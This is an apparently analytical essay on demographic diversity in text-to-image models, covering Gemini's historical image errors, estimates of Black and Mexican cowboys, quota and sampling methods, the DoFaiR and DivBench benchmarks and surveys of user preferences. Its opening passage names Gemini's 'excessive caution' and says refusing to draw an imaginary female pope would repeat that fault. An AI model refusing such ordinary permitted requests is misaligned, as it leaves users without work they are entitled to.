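A user who asks for "a female pope" or for the signers of the Declaration of Independence as Black women probably wants an imaginary scene, perhaps for a novel. The historical rule would exclude both, but the user has chosen the demographics, so none of the three targets applies. Raghavan similarly wrote that a user who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" should get one. Refusing to draw the female pope would repeat Gemini's other fault, excessive caution.

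Some prompts don't make clear whether the user wants historical figures shown as they looked or reimagined. A poster for a play about the founding fathers might show the historical men or the actors who play them, and productions such as the musical *Hamilton* have cast actors of color in these roles. An illustration for a school worksheet is more likely to need the historical men. If the purpose is unclear, the system can ask, or it can draw the historical version and offer a reimagined one.

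Whether a picture is an invention matters to viewers as well as users, because people share pictures without their prompts. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić cite a 2025 study by Shaw and colleagues that suggests people accept diversity more readily when its context is transparent and authentic. A short caption such as "an imagined female pope" would provide some of that context. Such a caption would also have helped in Gemini's case, but it would not have solved the main problem, which was that those users hadn't asked for an invention.

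### When history is more varied than its popular image

Switching off diversity measures for every historical prompt would be a mistake. For example, according to Smithsonian Magazine, historians estimate that one in four cowboys was Black, yet Black cowboys have no place in the popular narrative of the West. A model trained mainly on films and book covers would probably show too few of them.

The figure of one in four comes from the historian Kenneth Porter, who studied lists recording the race of men on crews that drove cattle from Texas to distant markets and railroads. Kersting's *Diversity on the Open Range*, a report written for a historic ranch site, gives Porter's estimate as 25 percent Black and 12 percent Mexican. According to Davis's *Black Cowboys*, George Saunders, who led an association of former trail drivers, had earlier estimated that the two groups together made up about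 a third of 35,000 men. Walker's *Outline of Texas* gives 5,000 to 9,000 or more Black cowboys out of 35,000, which is 14 to 26 percent.

Other estimates are much lower. Kersting cites Quintard Taylor's estimate of 4 percent for 1880, which relied on research by the geographer Terry Jordan. Jordan's figure, quoted in more detail in the opinion magazine Chronicles, covers only West Texas and leaves out camp cooks. Both exclusions probably lower the Black share, because many Black cowboys remained in the east of the state and, according to Porter, a disproportionate number of cooks on the southern plains were Black. The share also varied widely within the region. Jordan counted 295 Anglo-American cowboys and no Black ones in two counties, but 67 Anglo-American and 15 Black cowboys in a third.

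The reference site BlackPast puts the Black share at 3 percent in Texas and about 2 percent across the West by 1890. It attributes the decline to white men entering the industry and Black workers leaving for better-paid jobs. However, Kersting warns that censuses generally undercounted minority workers who moved around, so census-based estimates may be too low.

These estimates describe different groups of men, so they conflict less than they seem to. Porter's 25 percent best fits a trail crew leaving Texas, and Jordan's 4 percent fits ranch hands in West Texas. Neither covers all Western cowboys in the 1870s. The frequent repetition of "one in four" adds little support, because later writers often rely on Porter. For a prompt that mentions only cowboys and the 1870s, a range reflects the evidence better than a single number.

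The table below shows what some of these shares would mean for a user, assuming that the system samples each person independently and that everyone in Porter's estimate who was neither Black nor Mexican was White.

| Source of the shares | Black | White | Five faces all White | At least one Black person in four single-person pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, seven groups | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0.006% | 46% |
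| All US workers, 2025 | 12.7% | 75.7% | 25% | 42% |
| Porter, Texas trail crews | 25% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| Jordan, West Texas, 1880 | 4% | about 90% | 59% | 15% |

If a model draws only White cowboys by default, every row requires more variety than the model provides. On Porter's figures, the base rate requires more Black cowboys than equal shares do. Equal shares would also wrongly make East Asian and Middle Eastern men as common as Black men and White men. The ENIAC programmers, discussed earlier, are a similar case for gender, because more than half of them were women.

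Defaults can also underrepresent a common group, as Mucher and colleagues found with Imagen 4 Fast and present-day prompts. Going by Porter's estimate, a model with the same tendency would show too few Black cowboys. Turning off a diversity measure for such a prompt would restore the popular image of the cowboy, which is less accurate than a modestly varied one.

An overall demographic target isn't enough for a picture of a whole crew. Kersting reports that Black men could hold nearly every position but very rarely became trail boss, and that those who did led crews made up entirely of Black and Mexican men. Walker mentions a few drives on which everyone except the boss was Black. A system that assigned ethnicity at random within each crew could match Porter's percentages and still misrepresent who led the crews.

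Ranchers rarely hired women as cowhands, according to the US National Park Service, though a small number worked on cattle ranches and some Black and Latina women owned and managed their own. For a prompt about historical cattle ranches, a target of 50 percent women would therefore be far too high, but a target of zero would leave out the women who were there.

### Rare groups in small sets

Suppose a system uses BlackPast's figure of 2 percent for the West in 1890 and gives each user four pictures of one cowboy each. If it draws each person at random, the chance that at least one of the four is Black is

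1 − 0.98⁴ = 0.078, or about 7.8%

If the system instead rounds a quota, 2 percent of four pictures is 0.08, which rounds to zero, so no user ever sees a Black cowboy. The next table compares these and two other methods over 1,000 requests, or 4,000 pictures.

| Method | Sets with a Black cowboy | Pictures of Black cowboys |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw for each picture | about 78 | about 80 |
| Rounded quota for each set | 0 | 0 |
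| Running count across requests | 80 | 80 |
| One Black cowboy in every set | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Rounding makes each set as close to the target as possible, but it leaves Black cowboys out of all 4,000 pictures. Four White cowboys have a total variation distance of only 0.02 from the target, while a set with one Black cowboy has a distance of 0.23. Software that selects the closest set will therefore choose four White cowboys every time.

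In sets of four pictures, ordinary rounding removes any group with a share below 12.5 percent. On Porter's figures, a set would have three White cowboys and one Black cowboy. Mexican cowboys would never appear, although they were 12 percent of the men. Equal shares have the same problem, because four pictures can't show seven groups. If the software always chooses groups in the same order, the same three will always be missing.

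Rounding erases real minorities when a system applies it separately to every request. It is reasonable for a single set of pictures, because most cowboys in 1890 were not Black, so no individual picture is false, and users who want to see a Black cowboy can ask for one. That defense is much weaker for a service that answers thousands of requests, because its pictures as a whole would suggest that there were no Black cowboys, and users who have never heard of them wouldn't know to ask. Kersting notes that popular history masked their presence for decades, and a rounded quota would automatically have the same effect.

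The simplest remedy is to sample each person's demographics at random from the target distribution. Over many requests the shares will match the target, although about one user in 13 will see a set in which at least a quarter of the cowboys are Black. Users may mistake such a set for over-diversification, especially if someone posts it online without the other sets. Developers can answer that complaint only if they keep records of the distribution across all requests.

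A running count gives the right total with less variation. The system adds up the fractions that rounding would discard, 0.08 of a person per set, and shows a Black cowboy whenever the sum reaches one, which happens once in every 50 pictures. The count has to continue across users because most people will never request 50 pictures of cowboys.

Putting one Black cowboy in every set of four pictures would show the group at 12.5 times its share in 1890. This could be a good choice for a lesson about forgotten workers, but a caption should explain that the over-representation is deliberate. Ordinary sets could also have a one-sentence caption saying that some cowboys were Black or Mexican. Every user would then have that information, including the 92 percent whose four pictures show no Black cowboy.

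All of these remedies require evidence that the group was present. If a language model estimates 2 percent for a group that was absent, random sampling will wrongly include a member of that group in 7.8 percent of sets. For the signers of the Declaration, this would repeat Gemini's error, though less often.

Showing that a group was present is often easier than estimating its share. Historians can name Black cowboys such as Nat Love and Bose Ikard even though they disagree about the total. There is good evidence that women worked as cowhands, but the sources give no percentage. A developer could use a small provisional share, such as 1 percent, and record it as an assumption. At 1 percent, a woman would appear in about 4 percent of sets of four images.

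## Experiments on diversity instructions in historical prompts

The complaints about Gemini showed that a diversity measure can spoil a historical picture, but they can't show how often this happens because users tend to post the most striking failures. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the frequency in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. Their study appears to be the first systematic test of what happens when someone adds a diversity instruction, such as "from diverse racial groups", to a historical prompt. They built a benchmark, DoFaiR (Demographic Factuality Representation), and used it to test DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2. They couldn't include Gemini because Google had paused its pictures of people. Newer models have since replaced both models they tested.

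### How DoFaiR decides who was there

DoFaiR has 756 records, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each record names a historical event, a role in it, the group or groups that dominated the role, and every group that took part. For race, the possible groups are the seven that the FairFace classifier can label.

The researchers asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o for famous events on each of six continents in each of 11 periods since 1700, with three roles per event. To keep one group from dominating the list, they also told it which race or gender should be in the majority. GPT-4o then wrote search queries about each role, and software collected matching passages from Wikipedia. From these passages, GPT-4o identified the demographic groups, citing supporting text for each answer. The researchers discarded answers without a citation and sampled the remaining records so that every continent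 had an equal number.

Two college students checked 130 of the records by hand. Wan and colleagues report that 92.92 percent of the labels were correct, although the detailed figures in their paper average 93.33 percent. Labels for the dominant gender were the least accurate, at 88.33 percent.

Gaps in Wikipedia may matter more than these errors. If the retrieved passages don't mention a group, GPT-4o has no evidence that the group was present, and the record will probably list it as absent. A picture of a cattle drive with a Black cowboy could then count as a mistake because the passages repeated the popular image of the West. The students were told to search further when the passages were inadequate, but they saw only about a sixth of the records.

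### What the four scores count

For each record, the researchers prompted the image model to show the faces of representative people in that role. They labeled the faces with FairFace and used four scores to compare the labels with the record. For example, everyone in the role may have been White, while the picture shows five White people, one Black person and one East Asian person.

| Score | What it measures | Result in the example |
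|---|---|---|
| Dominant-group accuracy | For each group on the list, whether picture and record agree that it was or wasn't the largest | 7/7 = 100% |
| Involved-group accuracy | For each group on the list, whether picture and record agree that it was present or absent | 5/7 = 71% |
| Involved-group F-1 | The same comparison, with separate scores for the present and the absent groups | Lower than 71% |
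| Diversity divergence | Number of groups in the picture minus number in the record, divided by the length of the list | (3 − 1)/7 = 29% |

All four scores depend on which groups appear or which is largest, not on exact shares, so DoFaiR can't show whether a set of pictures matches a base rate. In the example, the involved-group accuracy would be the same if three of the seven people were Black. DoFaiR also scores each picture separately. If a group made up 2 percent of the people in a role, about 90 percent of pictures of five people chosen at random from that role would leave it out, and DoFaiR would count each one as missing a group.

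High race scores are also easier to get than they look. A picture that shows only White people in a role held only by East Asian people is completely wrong, but it still scores 71 percent on both kinds of accuracy because it correctly omits the other five groups. The paper counts White people as involved in 383 of its 600 race records, so a model that drew only White people every time would score about 72 percent for involved groups and 81 percent for dominant groups. The best results in the paper were 69.46 percent and 81.06 percent, respectively. Anything that adds groups to a picture will tend to lower its scores, because much of the credit comes from leaving groups out.

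### What the instructions changed

Wan and colleagues took two diversity instructions from earlier research, each with a race version and a gender version. The race version of the first asks for people "from diverse racial groups". The second adds the condition "if all individuals can be" in the role irrespective of skin color or race. The table gives the race results.

| Model | Instruction | Dominant-group accuracy | Involved-group accuracy | F-1 |
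|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | None | 77.38% | 64.90% | 60.03% |
| DALL-E 3 | "Diverse racial groups" | 72.29% | 56.63% | 51.94% |
| DALL-E 3 | "If all individuals can be" | 72.15% | 56.39% | 51.62% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | None | 78.23% | 63.70% | 58.73% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | "Diverse racial groups" | 76.06% | 58.56% | 53.96% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | "If all individuals can be" | 77.41% | 60.79% | 56.37% |

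Both instructions lowered every score for both models. Scores fell more for DALL-E 3, probably because it follows written instructions more closely than Stable Diffusion 2 does.

A model that responds to "from diverse racial groups" by drawing diverse racial groups has arguably done what the prompt asked, even if the image is historically inaccurate. The conditional wording is a fairer test of judgment, because a model can follow it and still depict the signers of the Declaration of Independence accurately, since not everyone could have signed. DALL-E 3 showed no sign of doing so. Its diversity divergence for race rose from 18.98 percent without an instruction to 28.44 percent with the direct wording and 31.01 percent with the conditional wording.

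Most of the errors were present without any diversity instruction. Unmodified DALL-E 3 had an involved-group accuracy of 64.90 percent, which means that an average picture was wrong about 2.5 of the seven racial groups. Combining this figure with the diversity divergence shows that the average picture included about 1.9 groups that the record didn't list and left out about 0.6 that it did. With the direct instruction, these figures were about 2.5 and 0.5, so the instruction mainly added groups that didn't belong and restored few that were missing.

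Some of the 1.9 extra groups may come from classifier errors. If FairFace labels 95 percent of faces correctly, a picture of ten White people has a 40 percent chance of containing at least one mislabeled face, which is enough to add a group. These errors occur with and without the instruction, so they cast more doubt on the baseline than on the change.

With the instructions, DALL-E 3 showed more racial groups in 54.7 percent of cases, averaged over the two wordings, and accuracy fell in 63.8 percent of those. The picture therefore became both more racially varied and less accurate in about 35 percent of all cases. The proportion for gender was about 26 percent. More than a third of the pictures that gained racial groups did not become less accurate, as one would expect if some of the real groups were more mixed than DALL-E 3's default.

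### How solid the headline figures are

Wan and colleagues report that, overall, the instructions increased divergence from real diversity levels by 181.66 percent and decreased factual accuracy by 11.03 percent. Both figures are relative changes. A fall from 64.90 to 56.63 percent, for example, is 8.3 percentage points but 12.7 percent in relative terms.

The 181.66 percent increase is the average of four changes in divergence for DALL-E 3. Under the two instructions, divergence rose by 50 and 63 percent for race and by 309 and 305 percent for gender. The gender increases are so large mainly because gender divergence started at only 5.22 percent. It rose to about 21 percent, or from 0.1 to 0.4 extra genders per picture.

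One of the gender results is also suspect. The paper's table gives DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 identical scores under the direct instruction (81.12, 71.68, 62.70 and 21.33 percent). Two models are very unlikely to match to two decimal places on four measures, so one row is probably a copy of the other. The headline average increase includes this row and would be 139 percent without it.

A smaller problem is that the 11.03 percent decrease equals the fall in involved-group accuracy for gender under the conditional instruction alone, while the average over all four comparisons is 11.35 percent. The race results are better evidence because they don't depend on the duplicated row. They support the more modest conclusion that either instruction made DALL-E 3 wrong about roughly 0.6 more racial groups per picture.

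### Fact-Augmented Intervention

Wan and colleagues also tested a remedy called Fact-Augmented Intervention, which keeps the diversity instruction but adds historical information to the prompt. A language model first identifies who took part in the event, then uses its answer to write an instruction for the image model. For the signers of the Declaration of Independence, the added instruction might be to show only White men.

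The method has two versions. In the recalled version, the language model answers a question about the role's racial or gender distribution using what it learned in training. In the retrieved version, it first receives passages from Wikipedia and bases its answer on them.

The researchers compared both methods with an alternative that needs fewer resources, which is to ask the language model to think step by step about the prompt. DALL-E 3's involved-group accuracy for race was 64.90 percent with no diversity instruction.

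| Addition to the prompt | With "diverse racial groups" | With "if all individuals can be" |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity instruction only | 56.63% | 56.39% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 64.81% | 62.92% |
| Recalled facts | 66.09% | 60.89% |
| Retrieved facts | 68.55% | 69.46% |

Step-by-step reasoning recovered most of the lost accuracy for race. It recovered none for gender under the direct instruction, where accuracy went from 71.68 percent (a figure from the duplicated row) to 70.00 percent. Wan and colleagues explain that nothing directs the reasoning towards historical facts. Even when the language model's output correctly included the fact that only men had taken part, the diversity instruction could lead it to plan ways to include women.

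The recalled version was less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. It did slightly better than step-by-step reasoning under one racial instruction and slightly worse under the other. Only the retrieved version clearly beat the unmodified model on this measure under both instructions. It also reduced the number of racial groups that didn't belong from about 2.5 or 2.6 per picture to about 1.6, fewer than in DALL-E 3's pictures without a diversity instruction.

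However, the test favors the version with retrieval, because Wan and colleagues used the same query process and source, Wikipedia, both to label the records and to supply facts to the image model. The language model was in effect reading the material GPT-4o had used to write the labels. The result is good evidence that DALL-E 3 draws more accurate groups when the prompt describes them. It is weaker evidence about how well retrieval would work for an event that Wikipedia covers badly, because the retrieved facts and the labels would have the same gaps.

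Even with this advantage, the pictures were still wrong about more than two of the seven racial groups on average. Some of those errors may come from the language model's summary or from FairFace, and the rest would be DALL-E 3's failures to draw what the prompt described. The team couldn't try the method on Stable Diffusion 2 because the longer prompts distorted its faces so badly that FairFace struggled to detect them.

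DoFaiR also can't show whether the remedy preserves diversity where it is appropriate. Every record concerns a real event, so a system that removed all diversity from every prompt could score well. A fair test needs some prompts that should produce a range of people and some that should not.

### DivBench: too little variety and too much

DivBench, a benchmark by Friedrich and colleagues, sorts prompts into open and fixed. They expect a full range of people for open prompts such as "detective", "pirate" and "software developer", but not for fixed ones such as "nun", "samurai" and "viking". They wrote and labeled the prompts by hand, so their labels depend less on a language model than DoFaiR's do.

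They generated 100 pictures per prompt and had Llava, a model that answers questions about images, label the people in them as female or male and as African, East Asian, Indian or Western. They then calculated precision and recall. Precision is the share of the groups shown that belong in the prompt's historical setting, so it falls when a model over-diversifies. Recall is the share of the groups belonging in that setting that the model shows, so it falls when the model shows too little variety.

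For example, if a model draws both men and women as popes, only one of the two genders it shows is correct, so its precision for gender is 50 percent. If it draws only Western farmers when four racial groups are possible, its recall for race is 25 percent. Read literally, the definition of precision counts groups rather than pictures, so one female pope in 100 pictures would lower the score as much as 50 would. Nearly all the models still scored high on precision, which suggests either that they made very few errors or that the counting was less strict.

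The tests covered nine models: four versions of Stable Diffusion (1.5, 2, 3 and 3.5), two of FLUX.1, DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 3 and Adobe's Firefly. Friedrich and colleagues present the scores as bar charts and describe the results as rankings.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Firefly | Lower than the others | Highest of the nine |
| The other eight models | High | Well below Firefly, with large differences between models |

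Over-diversification was therefore the exception. Most models rarely showed a woman or a non-Western person where the benchmark didn't allow one, but they showed too narrow a range of people for "farmer" or "CEO". These included Imagen 3, which Google used when it brought back pictures of people after the Gemini episode. Google may have removed much of the appropriate variety along with the inappropriate variety, although a test of an image model doesn't show what Gemini adds to a user's prompt.

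The DivBench and DoFaiR results are compatible because DivBench tested models with plain prompts, while the largest errors in DoFaiR appeared after researchers added a diversity instruction. Together, the results suggest that over-diversification usually comes from measures added to a model rather than from the model itself. Friedrich and colleagues don't say what Adobe did to make Firefly more varied.

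### Adding variety only where it fits

Friedrich and colleagues then tried to widen the range of people in Stable Diffusion 3.5 without causing over-diversification. They compared three methods.

The simplest method was a version of Fair Diffusion, which steers an image towards a chosen attribute while the model generates it. This version randomly picked "male" or "female", with equal probability, and a racial group. It ignored the content of the prompt, so it was as likely to steer an image of a pope towards "female" as an image of a chief executive.

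The other two methods first used a language model, Meta's Llama 3, to complete a sentence about what gender and descent the face of, say, a pope would have. Because its answers varied, the researchers ran the query several times and took a majority vote. Context-aware Fair Diffusion then kept the prompt unchanged and steered only the attributes that the majority answer left open, while prompt rewriting added the attributes to the prompt.

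| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | Highest | Highest |
| Context-aware Fair Diffusion | Second highest | Third, after Firefly |
| Random Fair Diffusion | Lower, because it altered fixed attributes | Lower than the three above |

Prompt rewriting did best on both scores, ahead of Firefly and the other methods. It used the same Llama 3 answers as context-aware Fair Diffusion, so the difference between them comes from how the image model received those answers. Friedrich and colleagues noticed that models do better when a word states an attribute, as "firewoman" does, than when it only implies one, as "pope" does. Rewriting makes the implied attribute explicit. Adding "male" to "pope" prevents some errors, which is why a method meant to add variety can also improve precision.

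A system that can tell open prompts from fixed ones can do well on both DivBench scores, because DivBench never applies both standards to the same attribute of the same prompt. This is compatible with *FACT-OR-FAIR*, a benchmark based on 19 real-world statistics, in which Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) prove that factuality and fairness trade off against each other. The trade-off arises when both standards apply to a single prompt. For example, if 10 percent of the people in a role were women, the total variation distances of the generated images from that figure and from an equal split would add up to at least 0.40, so getting closer to one target would eventually mean moving away from the other.

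### What DivBench leaves out

DivBench labels each attribute as open or fixed, so it has no suitable label for prompts about groups that were historically mixed but skewed. Black cowboys in the 1870s were a minority of uncertain size, so neither "full diversity" nor "White only" is a good label. Like DoFaiR, DivBench measures which groups appear but not whether their shares are plausible.

Friedrich and colleagues begin their paper with Gemini's racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers, but they list "wehrmacht soldier" among the prompts with a fixed gender, not those with a fixed race, so that classification would not penalize a model that repeated Gemini's error. The prompts with a fixed race include "desert nomad" and "sheikha", but none of the four racial categories available to Llava was Middle Eastern. The researchers describe these categories as simplifications for finding patterns of bias,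 not as claims about how people should understand the groups.

Combining precision and recall also involves a value judgment. The F1 score weights them equally, and Firefly had the highest F1 of the nine models despite over-diversifying the most. For example, a model with 80 percent precision and 80 percent recall has an F1 of 80 percent, while a model with 100 percent precision and 50 percent recall has an F1 of only 67 percent, even though it never shows anyone who doesn't belong. A publisher of history textbooks might well prefer the second model, and an advertising agency the first.

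### Models released in 2026

It isn't clear whether current image models still over-diversify historical prompts when someone adds a diversity instruction. Recent audits generally haven't tested this. The largest, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), collected 51,300 pictures from 27 systems, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. Its main prompts state the person's sex, ethnicity or nationality and present-day job, such as "Ethiopian female pharmacist", and name no historical event or period.

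Results for neutral prompts suggest that too little variety is still common. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* found that two commercial models strongly defaulted to White people, even when the wording changed slightly. This default would make a Black signer of the Declaration unlikely, but the finding doesn't show how the models would respond to an added diversity instruction, which made DALL-E 3's results worse.

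Prompt rewriting has probably become more powerful since Friedrich and colleagues tested it with Llama 3. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark of difficult image requests unrelated to demographics, compared two rewriters for GPT-Image-2.5. Rewriting prompts with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger general-purpose language model, raised the strict score from 14.9 to 33.0, while PromptEnhancer-32B, a specialized rewriter, made almost no difference. If the same holds for historical prompts, the choice of language model could matter as much as the decision to rewrite.

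A system that rewrites prompts well can still use the wrong demographic target. In *KG-FairDiff*, a language model proposes new prompts using relevant facts from a collection of about 1,200 statements on culture and bias. A validator accepts a proposal only if it brings the pictures closer to the fairness target and preserves the user's meaning. If the target is equal shares, any accepted change to a prompt about the signers of the Declaration would have to make the pictured signers less uniformly White or less uniformly male. Only the check on meaning could prevent this, and only if it treated "the signers" as already specifying who they were.

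## What users expect and who sets the default

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided which mix of people counted as correct. In *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) instead asked 719 people in the United States what mix they would find appropriate. The sample was representative by age, sex and ethnicity, but the survey asked only about gender.

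### The survey and its results

Participants first estimated 15 statistics, such as how many out of ten firefighters are men. Six of the questions were about the gender makeup of CEOs, firefighters, nurses, kindergarten teachers, thieves and terrorists. The other nine, on subjects such as depression, disguised the purpose of the study and made it harder for people to repeat their earlier answers. (The paper says "kindergartner", which usually means a child, but participants put men at 21 percent, so they evidently took it to mean a teacher.)

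The researchers then randomly assigned participants to the six groups, about 120 per group. Each participant saw 11 AI-generated images, each showing ten people, ranging from no women to ten women, and indicated which mix they found appropriate.

The table compares each participant's choice with their own earlier estimate. A "milder" majority means they kept the larger gender in the majority but by a smaller margin than they had estimated, and a "stronger" majority means they kept it by a larger margin.

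| Group | Average estimate of men | Same as estimate | Equal numbers | Smaller gender in the majority | Milder majority | Stronger majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEOs | 80% | 18% | 5% | 16% | 43% | 12% |
| Firefighters | 82% | 32% | 4% | 10% | 14% | 37% |
| Nurses | 24% | 26% | 9% | 12% | 29% | 18% |
| Kindergarten teachers | 21% | 30% | 3% | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| Terrorists | 85% | 24% | 3% | 13% | 23% | 32% |
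| Thieves | 73% | 26% | 4% | 12% | 14% | 31% |

The remaining answers came from people who thought the group was evenly split or got its larger gender wrong.

Across all six groups, 26 percent of participants matched their own estimate exactly, 5 percent chose equal numbers, and 12 percent put the minority gender in the majority. Another 14 percent chose ten people of the dominant gender despite having estimated that the real group was mixed. Richter and colleagues suggest that these participants wanted a typical example of the role and weren't concerned with its diversity.

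The researchers conclude that users want pictures to reflect reality as they perceive it. For every group, the average choice differed significantly from an equal split, in the direction of the participants' estimates. This was true of men and women, and of people with low and high scores on a scale of sexist attitudes. For firefighters, kindergarten teachers and thieves, the average choice did not differ significantly from the average estimate.

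The 26 percent figure probably understates how many people were trying to match reality. Among those who chose a milder or stronger majority, two thirds differed from their own estimate by only one person in ten, and some may have forgotten what they had estimated. Counting everyone who differed by one person as a match would raise the total to about 60 percent. That is an upper limit, because someone who estimated nine men and chose ten may have wanted a typical example.

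### Where people wanted more equality

The results for CEOs don't fit the conclusion well. Participants thought about 80 percent of CEOs were men, but on average they wanted men to be about 66 percent of the CEOs in the pictures. The average preference was therefore about halfway between their own estimate and an equal split, 14 points from the first and 16 from the second. Nearly two thirds of participants wanted more women than they believed there were, although for some the difference was only one person.

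The average also moved significantly towards equality for nurses and terrorists. For nurses, half the participants wanted more men than they had estimated. For terrorists, more participants chose a stronger male majority than a milder one. The shift probably comes from the 13 percent who put women in the majority, since each of them moved the average a long way.

Those 13 percent are hard to explain. Richter and colleagues classify answers that give a group's minority gender the majority as support for affirmative action. That interpretation makes sense for CEOs but less so for terrorists and thieves, yet participants gave such answers about as often for those groups as for nurses. Some of these answers may be careless or mistaken, in which case fewer than 12 percent of participants really favored over-representation.

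### Perceived and actual statistics

Participants' preferences matched their beliefs, which could be far from the truth. They estimated that 18 percent of firefighters were women, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics figure is 5.1 percent. A model that followed the official figure would show fewer than a third as many women as these participants expected. For CEOs, the gap can even change whether participants' preferences look closer to the actual share of women or to an equal split. The average participant wanted about 34 percent women, which is closer to an equal split than to the roughly 10 percent that Richter and colleagues cite for the heads of Fortune 500 companies, the largest US firms by revenue. A broader definition of "CEO" would give a different result.

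Individual preferences also followed beliefs only loosely. After the researchers controlled for whether a group was male-dominated and whether it was morally bad, each extra 10 points in a person's estimate was associated with 4.5 extra points in the share they wanted, compared with 10 if people wanted exactly the share they estimated. Forgotten or careless answers would lower this figure, so the true relationship may be stronger.

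The survey included no historical roles, and Richter and colleagues treat them separately because pictures of the past can be checked against facts. But if people apply the same standard to the past, they will want pictures that match the history they know. Someone who has never heard of Black cowboys would then prefer an all-White crew and might see an accurate one as over-diversified. A user's first reaction is therefore a poor test of accuracy.

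Participants judged a single picture of ten people, whereas a prompt such as "a firefighter" usually produces pictures of one person. Someone who wants two women in a group of ten may have no opinion about how many of ten separate pictures should show women. The survey also didn't specify a purpose for the pictures, and people might want one mix for a news report and another for a recruitment poster. The survey doesn't show what people outside the United States want, or what anyone wants for ethnicity.

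### Whether preferences can settle the question

There is a good case for giving users' expectations some weight, because people who ask for a picture have a purpose in mind and a developer should have a reason for overriding it. Richter and colleagues warn that trying to educate users through pictures could provoke a backlash and widen social divisions. They also worry that a model could move people away from their own standards without their noticing.

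However, pictures also affect people who didn't request them. A woman applying to a fire service has an interest in how pictures portray firefighters even if she never uses an image model. Simply counting preferences gives her no more say than anyone else, although the pictures may matter more to her.

The images people have already seen also partly shape their preferences. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about the makeup of real groups. If a model shows too few female scientists, users may come to believe that there are few, and would then say in a survey that they want images to show few. Richter and colleagues call for research on this kind of feedback loop.

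Richter and colleagues write that user preferences "alone cannot determine what is ethically appropriate", and that designers may reasonably put an ideal ahead of what users want. Designers who do so should make their value judgment explicit. Richter and colleagues also suggest that people might change their answers after thinking about the principles behind each target, which the survey didn't ask them to do.

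Research papers rarely meet this standard of openness themselves. Richter and colleagues observe that studies of image models seldom justify their choice of target explicitly, and that audits of things like facial expressions often use equal shares because no official statistics exist, which is a practical reason rather than a moral one. Smith and colleagues find, more narrowly, that audits of a model's numerical representations of words and pictures adopt equal shares without justifying that target well. The two criticisms aren't fully independent, because Richter and Uhl also co-wrote the survey by Smith and colleagues.

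The criticism is weaker against a paper that uses equal shares only to compare two methods, since the comparison can be useful even if no one should adopt that target. It is much stronger when a paper calls the result "fair" or a company builds the target into a product. The user survey can't supply the missing justification either. It shows that equal shares would surprise many Americans, but not whether equal shares are the right target.

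### Recognition instead of accuracy

Engelmann and Susser (2026) argue in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* that generated pictures should be judged by whether they support or undermine people's equal standing in society, not by whether they match reality. They draw on the political philosopher Nancy Fraser, who holds that justice requires "parity of participation", meaning that all adults can deal with one another as peers.

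According to Fraser, this requires both enough material resources and freedom from social norms that devalue some kinds of people. One of her examples is a Black banker on Wall Street who can't get a taxi to stop for him. He has plenty of money, so the injustice lies in how other people see him. Engelmann and Susser call this misrecognition and argue that generated pictures can contribute to it.

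They have three objections to accuracy as a standard:

- Accurate pictures can reinforce an unjust situation. They cite Safiya Noble's 2013 analysis of image search, in which "doctors" returned mostly men and "nurses" mostly women. This was roughly true of the US workforce, but it arguably strengthened the association of women with lower-status work.
- Someone has to decide what counts as an accurate picture of a group. Companies can consult members of the group, but the company usually selects the participants and decides whether their advice changes anything.
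- Social groups have no fixed boundaries, and their members disagree about what defines them. A single "accurate" portrayal can therefore impose one faction's view on the rest.

The last two objections apply more to pictures of a culture's customs than to the share of women among doctors. People may disagree about what a traditional wedding looks like, but a labor survey can count female physicians. Both objections also apply somewhat to racial targets, because someone has to choose the categories and decide who belongs in each. The objection about reinforcing injustice applies directly to demographic shares and is the main objection to copying present-day statistics.

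For historical prompts, recognition explains some reactions that accuracy can't. For example, a Black soldier in Nazi uniform offends more than a Black signer of the Declaration of Independence, although both depart from the base rate. If 2 percent of real cowboys were Black, leaving all of them out of a set of images adds very little to the total variation distance. But Engelmann and Susser count the complete absence of a group as a harm in itself, so they could still object to the omission.

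In other cases, the standard doesn't give a clear answer. Showing women and Black men among the signers might suggest to viewers today that both groups belong in public life. It might also hide the fact that the law excluded them, and so make later inequality harder to understand. Both effects concern equal standing, and which is larger depends on how viewers respond, which Engelmann and Susser don't test. They acknowledge that inaccurate pictures could reduce reliability and trust.

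Recognition also cannot produce a target distribution. Engelmann and Susser acknowledge this and quote Fraser's view that no algorithm or metric can calculate parity of participation. They want people to settle such questions by public argument. But a model given the prompt "a doctor" has to show someone, so it needs a default before that argument is over. Recognition is therefore more useful for rejecting bad defaults and deciding which errors are most serious than for choosing, for example, between 40 and 50 percent women.

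A public discussion could consider the survey results, but the survey can't replace that discussion because its 719 participants answered privately and didn't have to give reasons.

### Letting the user choose

One way to avoid a single answer is to let each user choose. De Simone, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2023), in *DiffusionWorldViewer*, built a tool that does this for Stable Diffusion. It generates five pictures from a prompt and displays their apparent gender, race and age as bar charts. The user can then generate new pictures with one of four settings:

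- Parity gives equal shares to every gender, race and age group.
- US demographics copies the makeup of the US population.
- Absolute editing lets the user select the groups that should appear.
- Relative editing provides a slider between the model's usual output and parity.

De Simone and colleagues tested the tool with 18 people from ten countries, 12 of them students. Every participant hesitated over which setting to use, and their choices varied by prompt. Five chose US demographics and five chose absolute editing. Four couldn't decide between parity and US demographics because they weren't sure whether to show an ideal world or the real one.

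Participants' reasons depended on the task. One chose US demographics for "a photo of a fashion blogger" because she wanted the variety of people one sees on the street. Another thought that parity could encourage rappers from groups that had never won a Grammy. These users' preferences were less settled than the averages in the survey by Richter and colleagues suggest, perhaps because they were making a picture. But the study was small, and most participants were young people at a university.

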